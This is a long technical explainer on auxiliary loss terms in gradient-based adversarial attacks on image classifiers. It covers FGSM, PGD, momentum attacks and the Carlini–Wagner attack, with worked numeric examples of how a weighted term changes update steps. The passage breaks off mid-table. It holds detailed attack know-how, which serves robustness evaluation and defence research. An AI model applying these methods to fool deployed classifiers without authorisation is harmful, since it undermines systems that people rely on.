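# Auxiliary Loss Terms in Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks

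## How gradient-based attacks work and where an extra term enters

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that the model makes a mistake on it. Gradient-based attacks use calculus to compute how the model's error would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. They then move the input in the direction that raises the error, and usually repeat this many times. An auxiliary loss term is a second quantity that the attack optimises together with the error so that the altered input also has some other property, such as looking unchanged to a person or causing a different model to make a mistake.

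In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the image-recognition network VGG-19 identifies a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. An attack then changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network misclassifies it.

### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. Most attacks start from the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. The loss is about 0.02 when that probability is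 0.98 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the input, which gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, with one entry per pixel value. An entry's sign shows whether increasing or decreasing that value raises the loss, and its magnitude shows how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the value. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradients used in training.

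The perturbation δ is the change to the input x, and x + δ is the adversarial example. The attack must leave the correct answer unchanged, so δ has to be limited. As a proxy for this requirement, attacks usually cap the change to any one pixel value at a budget ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of limit a poor match for real-world threats but defend it as a test, because a model that fails under so tight a restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

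The obvious reason to attack a model one wants to trust is security, because somebody else may attack it later. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks also measure how far machine perception still is from human perception, and that they test the worst case, which random testing rarely reaches. A system that fails once in a billion random trials will pass a million of them with a probability above 99.9%, whereas an attack searches for the failure directly.

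Regulation adds some pressure too, since the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) make that point in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and warn that a weak attack produces a false sense of security. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack as much as on the model. Cinà and colleagues compared implementations of one well-known attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. On a scale where 100% matches the best result from any tested attack, one library's version scored 90.9% and another's 26%.

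### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, spends the whole budget in a single sign step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The size of each gradient entry plays no part. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum w·x. A perturbation changes that score by w·δ, and under a per-pixel cap the largest possible change comes from δ = ε·sign(w). If the input has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn. The cap does not grow with n, but the effect does. Take a digit image of 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and a budget of 0.25: the score moves by almost 20, though no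 pixel has moved by more than a quarter of its range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the method to work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM drove a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% error and a stronger network to 89.4%. (That is a big budget, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.)

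The linear picture holds only near the starting point. The obvious repair is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, which gives the iterated method, I-FGSM. With T steps of size ε/T, starting from δ₀ = 0, it reads:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{T}\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x+\delta_t, y)\big)$$

Steps this short can never add up to more than ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used a slightly different version, with steps of one brightness level out of 255 and clipping after each. They ran both this attack and FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but increasing ε had almost no further effect until it reached 32 levels. The iterated attack found finer perturbations and caused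 misclassifications more often when ε was below 48.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) frees the step size α from the budget. The price is that a step can now leave the allowed set, so a projection, written Π, moves δ back to the nearest allowed point:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x+\delta_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

For a per-pixel cap, projection sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Usage of the name PGD varies, but *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes the common distinction that PGD is I-FGSM with clipping and a random starting point inside the budget.

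The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The runs ended at distinct peaks of nearly equal height. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. PGD has since been a default base attack, meaning the attack before any extra term is added.

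### Targets and access

All three formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. Kurakin and colleagues observed that on ImageNet this can produce uninteresting errors, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label t. It lowers J(x + δ, t) instead of raising J(x + δ, y), so the update changes only in the sign of the step and the label in the loss. To cover both cases, let A(δ) be the attack loss, which the attack maximises: A(δ) = J(x + δ, y) for an untargeted attack and A(δ) = −J(x + δ, t) for a targeted one.

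Computing ∇ₓJ also requires the model's weights. An evaluator who has them works in the white-box setting. One who doesn't can craft the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model. The iterated attack transfers less well than FGSM. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) crafted examples on the network Inception v3. FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and I-FGSM 100%, but on the related Inception v4 the rates were 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. They suggest that many greedy steps overfit the surrogate, so the perturbation ends up at a loss peak specific to that network.

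Their remedy, MI-FGSM, accumulates gradients over the steps and moves by the sign of the running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x+\delta_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x+\delta_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and μ = 0 recovers I-FGSM. The division evens out gradients whose scale varies from step to step. MI-FGSM kept the 100% success rate on Inception v3 and reached 48.8% on Inception v4. But the gain depends a good deal on the source and target models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. When they crafted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16, I-FGSM succeeded on 36.5%, MI-FGSM on 57.9%, and one-step FGSM on 54.6%.

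### The general objective

Every attack so far maximises a single quantity inside a budget. An auxiliary term R(δ) measures something else about the perturbation, and a weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much it counts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; A(\delta) - \lambda R(\delta)$$

With λ = 0, this is the base attack. The minus sign is for an R that should stay low, and it becomes a plus if R should be high. The update rule is the same, except that it uses the gradient of the whole expression instead of the gradient of A.

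This form is as old as the phrase "adversarial examples". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest perturbation that makes a network assign a chosen label l. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum instead, with pixel values confined to their valid range:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,|\delta| + \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta,\, l)$$

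Flipping the sign gives the general objective, where the attack loss is A(δ) = −loss(x + δ, l), the auxiliary term is the size of the perturbation, and c is its weight. Szegedy and colleagues described this as a penalty method and searched over c for each image. They wrote that they looked for the smallest c that works, which is odd because a larger c produces a smaller perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, more sensibly describes the search as finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

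The method worked on every image tested. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Examples made for one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

Unlike PGD, the attack by Szegedy and colleagues sets no budget for the perturbation. Only the penalty keeps the perturbation small, and as Dong and colleagues point out about such methods, this doesn't guarantee that the result stays under a required size. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats both designs as ways to pursue the same two goals, a wrong answer and a small change. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds, while fixed-budget attacks cap the change and try to maximize the error within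 that cap. Because the cap already limits the size of the change in a fixed-budget attack, the auxiliary term can be used for other purposes.

An equally early attack has both a budget and a term with such a role. Research on attacking classifiers is older than the 2013 paper on neural networks, which the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) criticises recent authors for forgetting. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attack lowers the detector's score within a maximum distance from the original file. Plain descent on the score could drift into regions where the detector had seen almost no training data, and get stuck there without evading detection. So they added a term, weighted by λ, that estimates how common legitimate files are near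 the current point and rewards high values. This pulls the search towards inputs that resemble legitimate files. They acknowledge that the path is then no longer the most direct one, so the attack may need more modifications to reach the same score.

### Four changes that look alike

Papers that propose a better attack usually alter one of four things, and often several at once.

An extra term is weighted and added to the attack loss, which is otherwise unchanged. For example, Biggio and colleagues add a density estimate.

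Replacing the attack loss swaps A for a different measure of the same error, and there is still only one quantity to maximise. A common replacement for cross-entropy is a loss built on the gaps between logits. The choice of loss can greatly affect an attack's performance. Cinà and colleagues compared two implementations of an adaptive form of PGD on ImageNet under the per-pixel cap and scored them by closeness to the best known attack. One reached 97% and the other 39.1%, and the difference they report is the default loss.

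Changing the update rule alters how the attack turns a gradient into a step. Adding momentum is one such change, so MI-FGSM and I-FGSM maximise the same function and differ only in how they compute each step.

Input-transformation methods compute the gradient on altered copies of x + δ, such as randomly resized and padded ones, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. The loss and the step rule can stay the same.

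Only the added term is an auxiliary loss term. The other three matter as comparisons because their effects are large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a term. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, I-FGSM had an average success rate of 27.7% over thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate. Adding momentum (MI-FGSM) raised it to 38.3%, and adding random resizing and padding as well raised it to 49.6%, all with plain cross-entropy. A paper that adds a term to MI-FGSM and compares the result with I-FGSM could therefore attribute momentum's gain of about ten points to the term, even if the term has no effect.

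An attack has an auxiliary term if its formula keeps the original attack loss and adds another term with its own weight. The formula is a better guide than published categories, which do not make this distinction. Wang and colleagues put both added regularisers and replacements of the loss in one class, "advanced objective function", and they classify a method that penalises the size of the gradient as a change to the gradient computation.

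Researchers have used such terms for quite different ends:

| Property | What R typically measures | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| The search reaches a misclassification at all | How common genuine inputs of the wanted class are near x + δ | Reward |
| The perturbation is small, sparse or smooth | Size of δ, number of changed pixels, jumps between neighbouring pixels | Penalty |
| People do not see or hear the change | A distance adjusted to human perception | Penalty |
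| The perturbation transfers to unseen models | Change in the surrogate's internal features | Reward |
| The model produces a chosen output | Distance between the actual and the chosen output | Penalty |
| The input stays printable, readable or valid | Distance from what a printer, a reader or a file format accepts | Penalty |

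## How an extra term changes each update step

A gradient-based attack follows the gradient of its objective, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Write g for the gradient of the attack loss A at the current perturbation and r for the gradient of the auxiliary term R. The combined gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta\big(A(\delta) - \lambda R(\delta)\big) = g - \lambda r$$

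and one step of PGD becomes

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g - \lambda r)\big)$$

For a reward, the argument below holds with −r in place of r. Both gradients change from step to step because δ does. The term's effect on each step depends on how the step rule uses the sum of the two gradients, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component.

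### The sign-flip condition

A sign step moves coordinate i up by α if gᵢ − λrᵢ is positive and down by α if it is negative. The base attack looks only at the sign of gᵢ. The two steps differ when subtracting λrᵢ carries the entry across zero, which happens if gᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign and λ|rᵢ| exceeds |gᵢ|. If they have opposite signs, the penalty already pushes the coordinate the same way as the attack loss, and no weight, however large, changes the step. Each coordinate where the signs agree therefore has a threshold, |gᵢ|/|rᵢ|. Below it the term has no influence on that coordinate, and above it the term decides the direction alone. (Exactly at the threshold the sum is zero and the coordinate stays put.)

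Suppose R is half the squared length of δ, so that r = δ, and that three coordinates have g = (0.8, −0.05, 0.02) and δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Since g and δ have the same sign in each coordinate, the combined gradient changes sign there once λ exceeds that coordinate's threshold, which is 8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. At λ = 0.1 the combined gradient is (0.79, −0.04, 0.01), which has the same signs as g, so the step is identical to the base attack's. At λ = 1 it is (0.7, 0.05, −0.08), and the second and third signs have flipped. At λ = 10 it is (−0.2, 0.95, −0.98), so all three signs have flipped and the attack moves straight back towards the original input.

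Every λ between 0.5 and 8 gives the same step here, but raising λ from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses one coordinate. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, list both effects as known weaknesses of weighted sums in general. A small change in the weights can change the result a lot, and very different weights can give nearly the same result. A real image has many thousands of thresholds, so the share of flipped coordinates should grow more gradually with λ than in an example with three.

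To first order, the base step raises A by α times the sum of the |gᵢ|, which is 0.87α in the example. Flipping coordinate i reduces that gain by 2α|gᵢ| and lowers R by 2α|rᵢ| compared with the base step. At λ = 1, A rises by only 0.73α, while R falls by 0.1α instead of rising by 0.3α. The coordinates that flip first are those where |gᵢ| is smallest relative to |rᵢ|, so a moderate penalty can leave most of the gain in A intact. At λ = 10, the objective still rises by 2.13α, but A falls by 0.87α, so a rising objective is no longer evidence of a stronger attack. After circumventing thirteen published defences, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. They advise against additional loss terms unless they are necessary.

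The thresholds also change as the attack proceeds. With the squared-length penalty, rᵢ grows with δᵢ, so |δᵢ| increases until it reaches about |gᵢ|/λ and then oscillates around that value, because each step past it is followed by a step back. If g stayed constant and λ were 1, the second coordinate would settle near 0.05 and the third near 0.02. The first would keep growing toward 0.8, but any ordinary perturbation budget would stop it long before that.

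### The same weight under other step rules

The sign step suits a per-pixel cap, as the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues showed. By the general rule that Tramèr and colleagues give, a cap on the overall length ‖δ‖₂ calls instead for the gradient divided by its length. In two dimensions a sign step has only eight possible directions, as *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) gives the angle θ between the sign step and the gradient it comes from:

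$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{\|g\|_0}\,\|g\|_2}$$

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and ‖g‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries. For the example g, the angle is about 51° before any extra term is added.

A plain gradient step, α(g − λr), has no thresholds. At λ = 0.1, the penalty doesn't change the sign step, but it halves the plain step's movement along the third coordinate. The effect of λ now depends on the step size, however. With the squared-length penalty, the step takes δ to (1 − αλ)δ + αg, so the penalty multiplies δ by 1 − αλ each time. And α can be large, because input gradients are small. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searched step sizes between 0.2 and 2 times the budget for sign steps and from 1 up to at least 30,000 for plain ones. At α = 100 and λ = 0.1, the factor is −9, so the penalty reverses δ and makes it nine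 times as large, until clipping limits it.

Dividing the combined gradient by its length removes that problem and keeps the proportions between coordinates. The table shows how far each weight in the example turns the step away from the base attack's step under this rule.

| λ | g − λr | Turn of the sign step | Turn of the length-normalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.79, −0.04, 0.01) | 0° | 1° |
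| 1 | (0.7, 0.05, −0.08) | 109° | 11° |
| 10 | (−0.2, 0.95, −0.98) | 180° | 102° |

The first coordinate makes up nearly the whole length of g, so flipping the signs of the other two barely changes the direction of a length-normalised step. A sign step gives all three coordinates equal size, so a weight of 1 is a much more severe penalty there than in a length-normalised step. A value of λ copied from a paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which step rule the paper used.

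Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the coordinate in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. Without averaging, that ratio is the sign of the gradient, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. With averaging, a coordinate whose gradient holds steady moves by nearly the full step size, and one whose gradient fluctuates moves less. A penalty too weak to flip a sign can still change an Adam step by altering the ratio. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has a distance penalty and no budget, uses Adam almost exclusively. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but more slowly.

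With an extra term, MI-FGSM normalises g − λr after the subtraction, which scales both parts equally and keeps their ratio. However, it takes the sign of the accumulated total, so earlier steps can outweigh the current one. Suppose the δ of the example came from a single earlier step that started at δ = 0, where r was zero, and that g has not changed. At λ = 0.6, an ordinary sign step flips the second and third coordinates. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 flips only the third, because the earlier step's contribution to the second coordinate outweighs the new one.

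Scaling g and r to equal length before adding them would make λ the relative weight of the two directions, regardless of the units of A and R. In the example, a relative weight of 1 corresponds to a λ of about 4.6 without the scaling.

### When a term has no effect

An auxiliary term may have no effect on an update step, most simply because its gradient is zero at the starting point. For example, the squared length of the perturbation δ has a gradient proportional to δ, which is zero at δ = 0. Any smooth measure of distance from the clean input, including distance between the model's outputs, also has zero gradient there because the distance is smallest at that point. This matters little for a penalty in a many-step attack, because only the first step is unaffected. In one-step FGSM, such a penalty has no effect.

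An attack that only maximises the distance between the model's original and perturbed outputs cannot start from the unmodified input, because the gradient there is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, faced this problem because their training method searches for the small change that most alters a model's output probabilities. They take the gradient at a tiny random displacement instead. The defence TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), starts a similar search from Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001.

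Whether an extra term affects the first step can depend on the details of the starting point. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) adds a term that rewards the squared distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the perturbation. The term's gradient weights each class by how far its probability has already moved, so it is zero until the probabilities change. The attack starts by adding random noise of +ε or −ε to every pixel value. The paper's formula measures the distance from the clean image's probabilities, so the term has a gradient at the first step. The printed algorithm instead measures it from those of the noisy starting image, so the term contributes nothing to that step.

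Projection can also cancel the extra term's effect. Once a coordinate is at +ε, a term that pushes it further up changes nothing, and the coordinate moves only if the sign of its update reverses. This affects most of an image early in the attack. When Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model using PGD with a budget of 8/255, 86.9% of the pixel values were at the edge of the allowed range after seven steps. The figure was 59.1% with plain gradient steps, but those steps lose more to clipping because removing the excess from an outward step also removes the information carried by its size.

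A cap on overall length produces a neater cancellation. Projection then rescales an overlong δ to length ε. Under a plain step with the squared-length penalty, δ goes to

$$(1-\alpha\lambda)\,\delta + \alpha g = (1-\alpha\lambda)\Big(\delta + \tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha\lambda}\,g\Big)$$

If αλ is below 1 and the result still exceeds the budget, rescaling removes the factor in front. The update is then exactly that of the base attack with a somewhat larger step, and the size penalty does not change the size of the perturbation.

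Postponing the clipping also has side effects. Yang and colleagues keep an unclipped copy of δ, add plain gradients to it, and clip only when they evaluate the model or output the final image. Robust accuracy after seven steps fell to 42.88%, against 43.19% for PGD and 44.54% for plain steps with ordinary clipping, so the gain over PGD is small. If the unclipped copy had gone past the budget, an added penalty would have to bring it back within the budget before the image changed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes a worse problem when the clipping is built into the objective. The derivative with respect to a pixel value beyond its limit is then zero, so the value can get stuck. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this by writing each pixel value as a smooth function that cannot leave the valid range.

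The remaining cause is a difference in scale. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives that the main part of the cross-entropy gradient carries a factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. When the model is 99.99% confident, the factor is 0.0001. This does not affect a sign step on the attack loss alone, because the factor does not change any signs. With an auxiliary term added, however, a tiny g puts every threshold near zero, and the auxiliary term controls the step. At even higher confidence, the computer's arithmetic can round the gradient to zero, which leaves the base attack without a direction too.

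The imbalance can reverse during a single run. For one of the losses tested in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. A weight large enough for the attack loss to affect the early updates left the distance penalty with almost no effect later. According to the paper, a fixed weight works only if the two terms stay roughly in balance.

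An attack can still make progress on a goal whose gradient is small. Bui and colleagues attacked four networks at once and measured the gradient of each network's loss. The average length was 0.98 for EfficientNet and between 4.29 and 7.35 for the other three, with a spread across images almost as large as the averages. With equal weights, the attack still fooled each network at a similar rate, 47% to 49%. A standard method that recomputes the weights at every step gave EfficientNet more than half the total weight. Success on EfficientNet rose to 56.1%, but the share of examples that fooled all four networks fell from 28.2% to 25.2%.

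Two gradients of similar size can still conflict. If r is an exact multiple of g, all coordinates have the same threshold, so a sign step is either the base attack's step or its exact reverse. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports a similar case from training a network to generate images that are both realistic and misclassified. As training went on, the gradients of the two losses came to point in nearly opposite directions. Those gradients were with respect to the generator's weights, so the result applies to pixel perturbations only by analogy.

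### What a usable term needs

A term affects the attack's updates only through its gradient, so R has to respond to small changes in δ, preferably in many coordinates. The number of changed pixels is unsuitable because it stays constant under almost every small change and jumps when a pixel returns exactly to its original value. The Carlini–Wagner attack for that measure instead runs its squared-length attack repeatedly, freezing the pixels that matter least to the outcome. The largest change to any pixel has a nonzero gradient only in the coordinate where that change occurs. The corresponding version of the attack replaces it with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold as the attack proceeds.

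Isolated kinks are less of a problem. The absolute value |δᵢ| has slope −1 below zero and +1 above, and at zero any number in between can replace the missing derivative; software usually uses 0. Rounding, for instance to whole brightness levels, is flat nearly everywhere, so its true derivative is useless. For such components, Tramèr and colleagues describe BPDA, which uses the real function in the forward computation and the derivative of a similar smooth function in backpropagation. For rounding, the obvious choice is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient is approximate, and its usefulness depends on how closely the smooth function matches the original.

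### Computing cost

Each step of the base attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. A term that depends only on δ, such as its length or the differences between neighbouring pixels, adds a little arithmetic per pixel but no extra passes through the network.

Terms on the network's outputs or internal activations add little computation if they use the same network as the attack loss. The forward pass already computes the activations, and a single backward pass through A − λR gives g − λr. The attack can compute the clean image's reference activations once, with one extra forward pass, and store them. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) uses an objective built on the model's outputs to choose starting points for attacks, and reports that one step takes roughly as much computation as one PGD iteration. A term that uses a second network, such as one that estimates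 visual similarity, adds that network's forward and backward passes to every step.

Each step takes more computation if the attack needs g and r separately, for example to compare their lengths. In the four-network experiments by Bui and colleagues, equal weighting took 640 milliseconds per example and the method that recomputes the weights took 1,770. They had not tried to optimise their code for speed, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

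Terms on gradients are different in kind. If R is the length of the input gradient, then r involves second derivatives: it equals Hv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and v is the input gradient scaled to length 1. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, H has about 23 billion entries. Fortunately the attack needs only the product Hv, and the difference between two ordinary gradients approximates it:

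$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x J(x+\delta+\xi v,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x+\delta,\, y)}{\xi}$$

with ξ a small number. The attack already has the second gradient, so the term costs one more forward and backward pass and roughly doubles the price of a step. Miyato and colleagues use the same approximation with ξ = 10⁻⁶ and save even more, because their second gradient is the one at the clean input, which they know to be zero. Wang and colleagues list two transfer attacks that penalise the gradient's length and rely on finite differences of this sort.

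If R depends on a random transformation of the input, a single draw gives a noisy gradient. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over n draws, which takes n forward and backward passes per step.

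## Setting the weight of an extra term

Each coordinate of a sign step has its own threshold, and the thresholds move as the attack proceeds, so the formula alone does not show which λ will work. Most researchers find a weight by trial and error. The Carlini–Wagner attack automates this search, and researchers still adapt it. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025), for instance, tailors it to an unusual type of network layer that had resisted the standard version.

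### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack looks for the smallest change that makes a model output a chosen wrong label t. The condition "the model outputs t" is all or nothing and has no useful gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* therefore replaces it with a function f of the logits and minimises a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

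Zᵢ is the logit for class i. The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than t, so the difference measures how far the logit of t is below it. The outer maximum makes f a hinge, which decreases as the logit of t rises relative to the largest other logit and becomes flat once it is higher by κ. With κ = 0, the paper's default, the attack loss stops affecting the optimization as soon as the two logits are equal. With κ = 5, it continues to have an effect until the logit of t is 5 above all others, which gives a more confident misclassification. In the notation of the general objective, A is −f and R is the squared length of δ. Because c multiplies the attack loss rather than the penalty, λ corresponds to 1/c, and a large c means a weak penalty.

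To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, the attack optimises a new variable w instead of δ:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite starting w, so the version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, multiplies the rescaled pixel values by a constant.

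The library's version sets the remaining parameter, c, over a series of rounds. It starts with a lower bound of zero and an initial value, then runs the entire minimisation at that value. If the result fools the model and is closer to the original than any earlier success, the attack stores it. The attack then raises c if the round failed, because c was too small, or lowers it if the round succeeded, because a smaller c may be enough. It repeats this until it has used up its rounds or c has reached an upper limit.

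A perturbation with a single coordinate is enough to show what the search is after. Suppose the attack succeeds once δ reaches 0.5, and minimise

$$\delta^2 + c\,\max(1-2\delta,\, 0)$$

When δ is below 0.5, the slope is 2δ − 2c, which is zero at δ = c. With c = 0.3, the minimum is at δ = 0.3 and the attack fails. For any c of 0.5 or more, the minimum is at the kink, δ = 0.5. So the goal of the search is to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

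Every c from 0.5 upwards has the same minimum, but the smallest is best because of how gradient descent approaches that minimum. With a step size of 0.01 and c = 0.6, δ climbs to 0.5 in 89 steps and then stays within about 0.01 of it. With c = 100, the first step takes δ from 0 to 2, four times the distance needed. Above 0.5 only the size penalty acts, and it shrinks δ by 2% a step. After another 69 steps δ falls below 0.5, and the next step takes it to about 2.5. With one coordinate this only wastes time, since there is only one way back. In an image, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a large c makes the early steps follow whatever direction reduces f most easily, regardless of distance, and the attack ends at a worse solution.

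The paper's measurements on MNIST fit this account. Values of c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and values above 1 always succeeded but gave larger perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The choice of f also matters. The logit of t rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so a hinge on logits provides the steady balance that a fixed c needs. A hinge on the softmax probability needed an average c of about a million.

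The search takes a lot of computation. Comparing the paper's loss functions took 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each for every image. The value found for one image also doesn't help much with the next. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best c for MNIST images, with values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,000-fold range. Attacks on models trained to resist them often needed higher values.

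In tables of results, "C&W" sometimes refers to a different attack. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021), as is common, uses the label for PGD with the hinge in place of cross-entropy. That version has a hard budget and no distance penalty, so it has no c to search for and, by the definition used here, no auxiliary term.

### Penalty or constraint

A constraint limits a quantity, while a penalty adds it to the loss, multiplied by a weight. PGD's budget is a constraint, measured in pixel brightness, and the result is certain to stay within it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points out that a weight only sets how much one quantity counts relative to another. The two may have different units, so a weight that works on one task can fail on another. The paper is about training networks, where each wrong guess at the weight uses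 up a full training run. In one of its examples, a bisection search needed seven runs to make a network about 50% sparse.

In convex problems, a hard limit gives the same solution as a penalty with the right weight. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For example, if we minimise (δ − 1)² with δ² as the penalty, the weighted sum (δ − 1)² + λδ² has its minimum at δ = 1/(1 + λ). Capping δ at 0.5 is therefore equivalent to setting λ = 1, and capping it at 0.25 is equivalent to setting λ = 3. Ramirez and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the constrained solution also minimises the weighted sum if the weight equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. This multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable value would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. Even in convex problems, one usually has to solve the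 constrained problem to find the multiplier, so the theorem does not provide the weight in advance.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its input. The many separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD are a sign of this. Without convexity, there may be no correct weight. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for angles between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. But cos x + c sin x always has its minimum at one end of the range, at 90° if c is below 1 and at 0° if c is above 1. Every fixed weight therefore either breaks the limit or keeps sin x far below it, with cos x at its maximum.

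A hard constraint is not always practical, because projecting onto it can be hard to compute. Projection onto a per-pixel cap only requires clipping, but there is no comparable formula for the nearest image that a model assigns to class t, or for the nearest one that people would find inconspicuous. Attacks mostly use penalties for such conditions.

### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose an attack can produce three perturbations, each with an attack loss (how far it is from causing the error) and a visibility score. Lower is better for both.

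| Perturbation | Attack cost | Visibility | Cost + λ × visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 1 | λ |
| Invisible | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6λ |

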